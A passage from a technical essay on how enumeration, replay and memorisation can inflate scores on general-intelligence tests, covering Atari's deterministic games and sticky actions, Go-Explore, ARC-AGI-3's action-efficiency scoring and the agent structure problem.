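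Schaul and colleagues chose the two phases because they thought counting every attempt would make agents too cautious to learn properly. Rewarding improvement would have been worse, because an agent could play badly on purpose at the start. They also wanted a program that evolves a good strategy over many quick games to compete on equal terms with one that reasons its way to a solution. An enumerating agent gets the same opportunity, so the objection from replay and search applies in full on short deterministic games.

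Chance and hidden information would make replay harder, and Schaul and colleagues want a game description language that can express both. The languages available at the time were narrower. One covered games with a finite number of states and no hidden information, another covered a subset of board games, and a third covered only games similar to Pac-Man. Restricting the test to games also leaves out tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a power station running.

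Many randomly generated games would be trivial or impossible to win. Schaul and colleagues argue that this would not affect the ranking much, because every minimally intelligent agent would solve the trivial games and every agent would fail the impossible ones. But this assumes that more intelligent agents do better on the remaining games. If many of those are short, deterministic puzzles, an enumerating agent could also rank high.

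### Hibbard's hierarchy and the difficulty of environments

Hibbard's earlier remedy excluded environments below a minimum program length. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that there is no clear way to choose the minimum, that a test without simple environments can't measure weak agents, and that large environments usually take longer to test.

In 2011, Hibbard proposed a hierarchy of increasingly difficult sets of environments. An agent's intelligence is the position of the most difficult set it can pass, so success in many easy environments can't make up for failure in hard ones. This would stop a trivial agent from building up a high score on simple locks, but it would not stop an agent that could pass the harder sets by searching for long enough. Hibbard's version for finite machines also counts the time steps an agent needs to pass, which would expose a slow search. However, the final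 score gives little information about how broad an agent's abilities are within the easier sets.

A hierarchy needs a measure of difficulty, and the length of an environment's program is a poor one. Go has short rules but is very hard to play well. Long programs can also produce easy environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a two-action environment that is simple except for a complicated region, which only one particular sequence of actions reaches. If that sequence is ten actions long, an agent that acts at random has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of missing that region.

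Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, measures an environment's difficulty by the complexity of the policies that succeed in it. He runs many policies in the same environment, records the reward each one earns, and estimates each policy's complexity by compressing its program. An environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it, and difficult otherwise. If all policies earn about the same reward, the environment doesn't distinguish between agents. He tried the method on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules, with agents placed among the cells.

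This approach would classify the repeated lock as easy if the agent had enough episodes. A policy of trying every code and keeping the one that works is short and averages 0.995 over 100,000 episodes on the ten-digit lock. A test that gave more weight to difficult environments would therefore give an agent that tried every code little credit for opening it. With only one episode, the same policy would almost always fail, and the lock would be difficult unless the code had a simple pattern or appeared on a screen.

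The calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires running many policies in every environment, and one policy may need many steps before its average reward becomes clear. The result also depends on which policies the chosen language can express. If the language can't express a search through all codes, for example, the repeated lock will look harder than it is.

Giving most of the weight to difficult environments would also hide failures at simple tasks. Schaul and colleagues defend the usual preference for simple environments on these grounds, with the example of a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes.

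## Atari games beaten by memorised action sequences

In 2015, Veness and other researchers reported that an agent that searched through long action sequences beat the best learning program of the time in most of the Atari video games they tried. Researchers have since changed the Atari benchmark to stop such agents from succeeding. Legg and Veness did not test such an agent on AIQ.

The benchmark, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), is software that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a way to develop and evaluate general AI. The agent receives the screen as a stream of images, chooses among 18 joystick actions and tries to maximise its score. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, one program should do well at many tasks without instructions for any of them.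 Commercial developers made the games, so AI researchers could not design them to suit their own methods.

### Why the games were deterministic

The Atari 2600 had no source of true randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers worked around this. Some games calculated random-looking numbers from a starting value stored in the cartridge. They calculated a new number every frame (screen image), even on the title screen, so the numbers depended on how long the player waited before starting. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness.

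Neither trick works on a program that always starts at the same moment and repeats the same moves. The ALE also restored the same starting state after each game. In almost all the games, the same actions therefore led to the same screens and points.

The Atari games had most of what an enumerating agent needs. They were deterministic, they ended, and a reset undid every mistake. The agent could use the score to tell which of two sequences was better, but not whether a sequence was the best possible.

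Trying every sequence was still infeasible. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) limited each game to five minutes, or 18,000 frames, and made each chosen action last five frames. An agent therefore chose among 18 actions up to 3,600 times per game, and the number of possible sequences has more than 4,500 digits.

### The Brute

Some of the same researchers had developed a program called the Brute, which tries to improve on the best action sequence it has found so far.

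1. Treat every history of actions and screens as a point on a tree, with the start of the game at the root.
2. Play a game and add its path to the tree. One sample of each action is enough, because the result will be the same next time.
3. Work back from the end of the game. The value of each action on the path is the reward it brought plus the value of the best known action after it. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity.
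4. Play again, taking the action with the highest value at each point, apart from an occasional random action.

Suppose the first game earns 300 points. In the second, the Brute repeats the same moves until a random action takes it off the path. It has no information about what follows, so all actions have the same value and it chooses at random until the game ends. If this game earns 340 points, the Brute follows the new path from then on. If it earns 250, the Brute goes back to the old one.

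The Brute is less likely to act randomly at points it has visited often. In the experiments by Machado and colleagues, the chance of a random action was 0.005/log(n + 2) after n visits, or about 1 in 900 after 100 visits. The search therefore stays close to the best path, which Machado and colleagues think suits most Atari games because the player's overall purpose matters more than any individual action.

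The Brute records the screens it observes, but in a deterministic game the same actions always produce the same screens, so the screens don't affect its choices. In effect, it replays a stored action sequence and keeps improving it. It also learns nothing general about the game. If two different histories lead to identical screens, the Brute treats the histories as unrelated and has to learn what to do after each one.

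The Brute needs games that award points along the way, so it would do badly on the ten-digit lock from the earlier example. It would value a failed code at 0 and an untried code at minus infinity, so it would keep entering the failed one. After 100 visits to each point on that path, it would try a different code less than once in 100 episodes.

Machado and colleagues compared it with two learning methods on five games. One was DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. The other was Sarsa(λ), a related method that here used screen features designed by researchers. Each agent played for 50 million frames, nearly ten days of continuous play, and its score was the average over its last 100 games.

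The Brute scored 6,909 in Asterix, against 4,173 for Sarsa(λ) and 3,501 for DQN. In Space Invaders, it scored about twice as much as either of them. It lost in the other three games, and in Freeway it scored only 1.1, against 32.2 for DQN. Freeway gives a point only when the player gets a chicken all the way across a busy road. Random play rarely achieves this, so the Brute probably had few scoring action sequences to extend.

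The Brute did better in the 2015 results. Machado and colleagues note that it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games under a different evaluation protocol. Either way, a high score in the deterministic ALE did not show that an agent could respond to what was on the screen.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small change called sticky actions. In each frame, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the action it carried out in the previous frame instead of the agent's new choice. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, the average delay is a third of a frame, or less than a hundredth of a second. An action chosen for five frames in a row has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of never taking effect.

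These short delays add up for an agent that depends on exact repetition. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is about 0.3 per cent. A late action can also produce a screen that is not in the Brute's tree. The Brute then has no stored values to use and plays at random.

Machado and colleagues repeated their experiment with sticky actions. The table gives average scores without and with them.

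| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | Sarsa(λ), without | Sarsa(λ), with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

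With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62 per cent of its score in every game, and 96 per cent in Asterix. DQN's scores changed by at most 11 per cent. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, although Sarsa(λ) also lost almost a fifth of its score in Asterix and Space Invaders.

They had wanted a change that would leave the games just as hard for agents that didn't rely on determinism. Later results cast some doubt on whether they achieved this. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) compared four agents from the DQN family under the settings of the original publications, which had no sticky actions, and under new default settings, which did. Scores in Seaquest and Space Invaders were on quite different scales under the two settings, which Castro and colleagues attribute mostly to sticky actions. The ranking in Seaquest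 also changed, with the agent C51 leading by a wide margin under the old settings and the agent IQN leading under the new ones. Several other settings also differed, so sticky actions may not be the only reason for the change in ranking.

### Why random starts are not enough

Researchers had already tried other ways of adding chance. The most common was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, usually up to 30, before it began to play. This defeats an agent that has only one stored sequence, because the sequence begins at the wrong moment, but the game remains deterministic after the start.

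A Brute-like agent can therefore learn a separate sequence for each start. Delays of 0 to 30 frames produce at most 31 different games, and the agent's tree branches as soon as their screens differ. Dividing 50 million frames equally among 31 starts gives each about 1.6 million, or about 90 five-minute games. The search is slower but otherwise works as before. In Freeway, the idle frames have no effect, according to Machado and colleagues.

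Another method starts the agent at a random point in a game that a person played. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but everything after the start is still deterministic. Scores from different starting points are also hard to compare. For example, a player can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not when starting late in the game.

Random frame skips add chance throughout the game by making each action last for a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues consider this the closest alternative to sticky actions. They object mainly that the agent can't react to events until its current action ends.

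With sticky actions, the agent can choose a new action in any frame. This matters in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. An agent about to land on an edge can release the joystick early, and the old action will probably have ended by the time it lands. Replacing some actions with random ones would be more dangerous, since one wrong jump can lose a life.

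### Neural networks that memorise

The Brute's designers built it to exploit determinism, but ordinary training can also produce agents that depend on exact repetition. Hausknecht and Stone studied two agents produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly varies neural networks and keeps those with the highest scores. "Memorizing-NEAT" evolved on deterministic games, and "Randomized-NEAT" on the same games with a 0.5 per cent chance of a random action in each frame.

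The second agent scored lower in deterministic games but handled disturbances better. Hausknecht and Stone tested both agents on 61 games with three kinds of noise, looking for a kind that would hurt the memorising agent's performance but not the other's.

Starting with up to 499 idle frames changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it always scored zero. But the idle frames also badly affected the randomised agent, so Hausknecht and Stone thought this test might be too harsh. Replacing even 0.5 per cent of actions with random ones greatly reduced the memorising agent's performance. Randomly repeating the previous action harmed the memorising agent just as much but had very little effect on the randomised agent, so it was the best of the three tests.

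These results are consistent with the Brute being able to handle random starts. The memorising agent encountered them only after its evolution had finished, but the Brute would encounter them while still learning and could add a branch for each one.

Hausknecht and Stone asked whether an agent that has memorised many deterministic games can count as general. They also suggested that two-player games might eventually be a better test, since the opponent would make them unpredictable.

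### Go-Explore

Some Atari games give so few rewards that neither the Brute nor DQN can make progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of hazardous rooms, and an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first points. With sticky actions, DQN scored an average of zero after 200 million frames.

A team at Uber used determinism to get around this problem. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced a method that keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best action sequence for reaching each one. To decide whether a place is new, the method shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and compares it with those in the archive.

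Go-Explore chooses a place from the archive, returns to it and takes random actions from there. It adds any new places it finds, and if it finds a better route to an old place, it replaces the stored route. The Brute follows the path with the highest score so far, but Go-Explore also keeps places that have yielded no points and may lead somewhere useful later.

Go-Explore can return to a place by loading a saved state of the game or by replaying the stored actions that led there. Replay works only if the game is deterministic. Go-Explore solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster with loading than with replay.

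The search produces a fixed action sequence that fails if anything goes slightly wrong. Go-Explore then trains a neural network, using several such sequences as demonstrations. Training starts near the end of a demonstration and moves to earlier and earlier points. The designers add randomness to the game during this stage, so the network has to learn to recover from disturbances. The final policy is closed-loop, meaning that it chooses actions based on what is happening in the game.

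Lehman and colleagues reported that Go-Explore averaged more than 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a previous best of 11,347. It used code that identified the player's position, room, level and number of keys held. Without this code, Go-Explore averaged 35,410.

### The dispute over training

Critics objected that the comparison was unfair because Lehman and colleagues had tested their agents with random idle starts, while the previous record came from a test with sticky actions. In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues answered this objection by using sticky actions in both the second stage of training and the final test. Their comparisons also excluded rival results obtained only with idle starts.

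The table gives some of their results without game-specific help. The last two columns are for the action sequences found in the deterministic game and for the trained network with sticky actions.

| Game | Average human | Previous best | Sequences found | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
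| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

With game-specific help, the final trained network averaged over 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. A memorised action sequence could not have done this reliably with sticky actions, so the objection that an agent is only replaying memorised actions doesn't apply to this network.

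Ecoffet and colleagues also report that the sequences alone beat the average human in all 55 games they tried, and the best learning agents in 85.5 per cent of them. These figures are weaker evidence of an ability to respond to events, because the sequences came from deterministic games, whereas the learning agents had faced sticky actions.

A second objection was that Go-Explore could load saved states during training, while competing agents had to play their way back from the start. Lehman and colleagues replied that determinism "can be made an ally". Nearly all simulators can be made deterministic and can save their state, and engineers often train robots in simulation before using them in the real world. In their view, it therefore makes sense to find a solution under easy conditions first and make it robust afterwards.

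A deterministic search can choose a poor route if the highest-scoring one depends on perfect timing. Suppose one route earns 100 points but requires ten changes of action at exactly the right moments, and a safer route earns 50. The search selects the first route. With sticky actions, all ten changes happen on time in only about 6 per cent of attempts, so if any delay is fatal, that route earns about 6 points on average. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that some lucky sequences may be impossible to repeat reliably, but say this was not a major obstacle in their experiments. The problem may have contributed to the lower scores of the final policies in Gravitar and Venture.

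Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version of Go-Explore that doesn't load saved states. It trains a network to travel to places in the archive, so it can learn with sticky actions from the start of training. With game-specific help, it averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. The Montezuma's Revenge score is about an eighteenth of what the version that loads saved states achieved, but more than eight times the previous best. Go-Explore's success therefore didn't depend entirely on determinism, although determinism helped a great deal.

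The final scores also don't penalise a slow search, and neither does the test that Schaul and colleagues proposed. The main experiments used 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of continuous play, which is 150 times the usual training budget of 200 million frames. Some other large systems used similar amounts.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 are now a common setting, and *Dopamine* made them its software's default in 2018. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes them as the feature that makes the ALE's originally deterministic games stochastic. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses them for both training and evaluation on 57 games. It also follows the other main recommendations of Machado and colleagues by offering all 18 actions and ending episodes only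 when the game is over.

Practice still varies. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows the same three recommendations but notes that most research with sticky actions still gives agents only the actions that have an effect in the game being played, which should make the task easier. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines sticky actions with up to 30 idle frames at the start. It also makes each action last 16 frames and acknowledges that this departs from the standard protocol.

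Some researchers still train agents on deterministic games and add randomness only in the final test. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) does this explicitly to guard against memorisation. The test can expose a policy that depends on exact repetition, but unlike training with sticky actions, it doesn't let the agent learn to handle delays.

*STORI* (2025) goes beyond sticky actions by adding several kinds of randomness to games such as Breakout and Boxing. Some of this randomness depends on the agent's actions and some does not. The paper also describes the Atari 100K benchmark, which limits training to 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. This allows only about two dozen five-minute games, so an agent like the Brute would have little time to search.

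Researchers have also begun to use Atari games to test models that process both images and text. *AtariBench* (2026) lets each model play for 30 seconds rather than until it runs out of lives. Under the old rule, a model's strategy affected how long it played, and scores varied much more from run to run.

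## ARC-AGI-3, a game benchmark that counts every action

Researchers responded to the Brute by adding sticky actions to the Atari games, so that repeating an exact sequence of actions stopped working. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, keeps its games deterministic and changes the scoring instead. The nonprofit ARC Prize presents the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which treats intelligence as efficiency, measured by how few actions an agent needs to complete a game it has never seen.

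### The games

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The designers avoid numbers, letters and familiar symbols, so that knowledge of a language or culture gives no advantage.

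Each game has at least six levels in a fixed order. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for a competition.

These games have almost everything an enumerating agent needs. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) note in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the games are deterministic. A level restarts when the player runs out of steps, and the agent can tell that an attempt has won because the next level starts.

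Unlike the plain combination lock, the games contain clues. ARC Prize tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. A 20-digit lock with no clue to its code would almost certainly fail this test, so the rule excludes most games in which players can do no better than search blindly.

### The score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions, h, that the median first-time player needed, counting only players who completed the level. An agent that needs a actions scores

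(h/a)²

up to a maximum. An agent that matches the human number scores 100 per cent, one that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Without the squaring, an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, which the designers thought too generous.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its text sets the limit at 115 per cent, but its formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132 per cent. The current official rules use the 115 per cent limit, so an agent that finishes a 20-action level in 17 actions scores 115 per cent.

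The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a game with six levels, the last level counts for 29 per cent and the first, the tutorial, for less than 5 per cent. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that fails only the last of six levels can't score more than 71 per cent. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

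The extra 15 per cent lets an agent make up for a weak level. If it earns the maximum on the first five of six levels, it can take about a quarter more actions than the median player on the last and still score 100 per cent for the game. Until April 2026 the limit was 100 per cent, so one weak level ruled out a perfect score. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives this as the reason for the change. At the same time, ARC Prize changed the standard from the second-best player to the median. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match the lowest number of actions.

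### Why only first contact counts

Suppose people solve a level in 20 actions, and an enumerating agent finds a solution after 2,000. Its score is (20/2,000)², or 0.01 per cent. If the agent then restarts the game with the solution stored, it replays the 20 actions and scores 100 per cent, 10,000 times its first score. It might use fewer actions than the median player, whose total includes exploratory moves that a stored solution can leave out.

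The score therefore measures learning only when the game is new to the agent. For the same reason, ARC Prize let each human participant play each game only once. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that ARC Prize counts only a player's first run so that it measures "learning efficiency, not memorization".

A first run can include many failed attempts. An agent may restart a level, but its earlier actions and the restart itself still count. The enumerating agent can search as it did on the lock, but every failure counts against it, and it can't make up for them by winning repeatedly afterwards.

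ARC Prize itself released a program that replays recorded human play and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores 100 per cent on all the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what appears to be the same program at 95.3 per cent. Either way, a replay agent that ignores the screen gets a nearly perfect score, as Dobrev's "cramming" programs would on a known set of test worlds. A high score on the public games therefore can't show that an agent learns unless one also knows how its designers prepared it.

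### Private games, action limits and random play

The main defence against replay is secrecy, because nobody can store the solution to a game they haven't seen. The designers also gave the private games different rules from the public ones. They had seen that developers could prepare for the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used still puzzles, by generating millions of similar puzzles and training a model on the solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

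The designers checked whether two games were different enough by comparing the lengths of programs that solved them. If a program that solved both games was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This check limits how much a stored solution to one game can help with another.

The 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models are less secret, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. The comparison is hard to interpret because the original paper says the private games are harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

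In official tests, an agent must complete each level within five times the human median number of actions. On the 20-action level, the enumerating agent would have to stop after 100 actions and would score 0 instead of 0.01 per cent. ARC Prize introduced this limit mainly to save money. It makes little difference to the scores, because even an agent that finished a level just within the limit would earn only 4 per cent for it.

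The designers also checked that random play would rarely win. They mapped the states a player could reach in each level and estimated how often random play would win. Their limit was once in 10,000 attempts, although they accepted some lucky wins in tutorials. In the first level of the game ls20, random play wins once in 355 attempts. They also ran a million random moves and required that these complete no level after the tutorial.

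These checks don't rule out a program that searches systematically and remembers where it has been.

### Exploring the real game

Rudakov and colleagues built such a program for a preview version of the benchmark, which had six games and 52 levels. The program needs no training.

1. Divide the screen into patches of a single colour, and ignore anything that looks like a status bar.
2. Sort the patches into five groups, from those most likely to be worth clicking to those least likely.
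3. Record each new screen as a point on a map, and record where each action leads.
4. Try an untested action from the most promising group. If the current screen has none left, take the shortest known route to one that does.
5. When no untested actions in that group are within reach, add the next group.

The patches help because some games allow 4,096 different clicks on every screen. The map helps because many action sequences lead to the same screen, and this program, unlike the Brute, needs to explore that screen only once. The method assumes the game is deterministic and the screen shows everything relevant. Rudakov and colleagues say it would fail otherwise.

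With 4,000 actions per game, the program solved ten levels across the three games that were then private. Random play solved six, and an agent that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code solved five. With up to 96,000 actions per game, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. A programming error hurt its performance in the official competition. It still came third because the preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties.

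Some levels required a lot of search. In the game vc33, the program typically needed nine actions for the first level but 69,000 for the sixth. People need about 50 actions for level 6 in the later version of the game. If the preview level was similar, the program would score about 0.00005 per cent on it under the current rules, and the official limit would have stopped it after about 250 actions.

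The same search can therefore rank near the top or score almost nothing, depending on whether the score counts completed levels or actions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the top two entries in the preview also tried as many actions as possible in case a combination won by chance. The winner used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen.

### Searching inside a model

By 2026, the most successful systems had moved much of their search out of the game. The rules count only actions sent to the game, not reasoning, running code or internal retries. An agent can therefore write its own simulator of the game and test any number of moves there.

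*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Schema is a harness, software that connects a language model to the game and gives it tools. The model explores the game and writes its rules as a program. The harness tests the program against every move made so far and reports wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct the rules. The model can then use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves. The harness plays that sequence in the real game one move at a time and stops as soon as the result differs from the prediction.

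In level 3 of ls20, the search went through 2,496 nodes, or points in the tree of simulated moves, and found a 15-step solution. The simulated moves did not count as actions. Rudakov's program, which had to search in the real game, never solved the third level of the preview version.

With the language model Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 per cent on the 25 public games and used 57 per cent as many actions as the human standard. The same model scored 58.7 per cent with ordinary coding tools, which let it run code and keep notes.

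Search accounted for only part of this improvement. Using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested it on the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score on ten hard games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without tests against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without planning tools | 59.2% |
| With rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
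| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Without the planning tools, the agent still earned about four-fifths of its original score, because the language model could work out routes itself. But those routes could be much longer. In one level it took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. The score fell most when the agent was allowed to continue with a plan after events in the game had contradicted it.

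Fitting past moves is also not enough to make a simulator good. In *MEMENTO 3*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has seen walls only in column 7. "A box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both fit everything it has seen. If the next wall is somewhere else, a search that uses the second rule can produce a plan that works perfectly in the simulator but fails in the real game, where every action the agent takes still counts.

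MEMENTO 3 keeps its rules in ordinary language and translates them into code. It scored 100 per cent on the public games, using 44 per cent as many actions as humans. Other agents that build simulators don't all score as well. On the community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores, Tycho has 100 per cent, OPINE-World 78.4 per cent and DreamTeam 38.1 per cent. These agents used different language models, so the differences in score don't come only from how they built their simulators.

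All these scores are for public games, whose solutions are available online. Schema's score with Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to come from memorised solutions, because the model's training data ends in January 2026, before ARC Prize released most of the games. But a harness's designers can still adapt it to games they know. In an early test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another.

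### Whether free search brings the enumerating agent back

Blind search can succeed again once an agent has a correct simulator, because the game is then deterministic and known. Hutter considered this case trivial. The number of moves the agent simulates does not affect its score.

The agent still has to obtain a correct simulator, and the actions it takes to learn the rules count towards its score. A sequence enumerator can't obtain one, because it learns only whether each sequence won. Schema and MEMENTO 3 have to choose informative actions and work out rules that also hold in situations they haven't seen.

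In principle, a program could enumerate the rules too, by working through a list of possible simulators as Lattimore and Hutter's agent works through its list of environments. It would make sense to try short simulators first, since Zhao and colleagues tell their agent to prefer simple rules when several fit. If the game's true rules were short, this program might need few real actions.

Its only obstacle would be computing time. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, and a simulator for one of these games could easily be longer than that. *ARC-AGI-3* publishes the cost of each run beside the score but doesn't include it in the score. Counting actions therefore penalises blind search in the game, but the score would also have to count computation to penalise blind search in a simulator or through possible rules.

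Whether this is a flaw depends on the definition of intelligence. The imagined program would be closed-loop and learn from little experience, so it would deserve its high score if intelligence means needing few attempts. The score would be misleading if intelligence also means finding the answer without checking an astronomical number of possibilities.

### Scores in late 2026

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2 per cent for that model. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. Some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent, still scored very low.

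ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines a model that in September became one of the first to come near the maximum score. In one set of runs, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind search in the game could not produce this result. The model also had no tools for running a search program, because ARC Prize doesn't provide them by default. Astra kept track of the rules and its plans in a compact notation of its own.

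It may still have searched in its private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see. When the researchers gave it code tools in a separate test, it wrote search programs. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program that found routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved.

Astra's score depended heavily on what the harness kept between actions. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which kept only the notes the model selected. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also kept its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose private reasoning the test software discarded after every action. A low score can therefore reflect lost memory as well as poor learning.

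*momom2's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, criticises the scoring formula for punishing any performance below the human standard so severely that the result is "close to a binary metric". The complaint is partly right. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person still gets 25 per cent, but one that needs 100 times as many gets practically the same score as one that needs 10,000 times as many. ARC Prize found a similar divide in the models themselves, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

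The caps also hide differences among the best agents. An agent that needs 10 per cent fewer actions than the median person on every level scores 100 per cent, as does one that needs 90 per cent fewer.

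## Whether good performance rules out a lookup table

GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not settle how much it had searched in its private reasoning. Any test based on behaviour has this limitation, because very different programs can produce the same actions. Legg and Hutter accepted that a huge lookup table could get a very high Υ. Some AI safety researchers hope to prove that a program that performs well enough in enough environments must have a certain kind of inner structure.

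### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a problem John Wentworth described in 2022. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to make the question precise. Behaviour is agent-like if it steers the world towards a particular kind of outcome. As a working hypothesis, an agent-like structure has a world model that improves with observation, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to pick the best result.

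Altair's framework has five ingredients:

- a class of environments
- a class of policies, described in enough detail to show how each one works as well as what it does
- a measure of each policy's performance across all the environments up to time T
- a limit of ℓ bits on the length of a policy's description
- a degree of agent structure, which is 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a lookup table

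He hopes to find a function f(ℓ, T, ε) that gives the least agent structure a policy can have if its description fits within ℓ bits and its performance at time T is within ε of the ideal. Ideally, f would approach 1 as policies run longer, the gap ε shrinks and the length limit tightens. Someone who knew a machine-learning model's size, running time and performance could then work out how agent-like it must be inside.

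The length limit can't be too small, because very short programs can't do much, so Altair keeps it at or above the length of an actual agent. He calls his framework a loose formalism and not yet a conjecture, since most of its parts are still undefined, and he would be as excited by a disproof as by a proof.

The enumerating agent is an obvious candidate for a disproof. It generates possible actions and recognises a win, which might count as a crude planner and goal, but it has no world model. Its average performance in Dobrev's deterministic games still approaches the ideal. If the environment class contained only such games, f could not approach 1 unless blind search counted as full agent structure.

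Altair uses mazes to explain why the class has to be diverse. A policy of keeping to the left-hand wall always reaches the end of a maze without loops. It needs no map, plan or memory of where it has been, so a perfect record in such mazes is not evidence of agent structure. If the class also included mazes with loops, the wall follower would fail some of them, because it can circle a detached block of wall forever. An enumerating agent would still succeed if each maze reset after a failed attempt.

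For a large class of environments, Altair would probably weight each one by something like description length, as Υ does. He adds that an agent should be able to reasonably anticipate the weights. He also says that uncomputable weights seem unfair, and the weights in Υ are uncomputable.

### Long tables need long programs

The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, and Harwood works out how much it excludes in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A black box that returns the correct value of a function for every string tested could contain either a program that calculates the function or a lookup table. The program's length is fixed however many strings one tests, but the table grows with the number of tests because it must store every input and output it gets right.

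Compression can shorten a lookup table, but only up to a point. Suppose the table has N entries, counting inputs and outputs separately. In the best code, an entry that appears c times takes log₂(N/c) bits each time, so common entries get shorter codes. If all the entries are different, the total is N log₂ N bits. A table of 100 inputs and 100 outputs, each a billion bits long, takes 200 billion bits in full. With the best code, the entries take only about 1,529 bits if they are all different. A working table would be longer, because this figure leaves out the program that encodes the inputs, searches the table and decodes the outputs.

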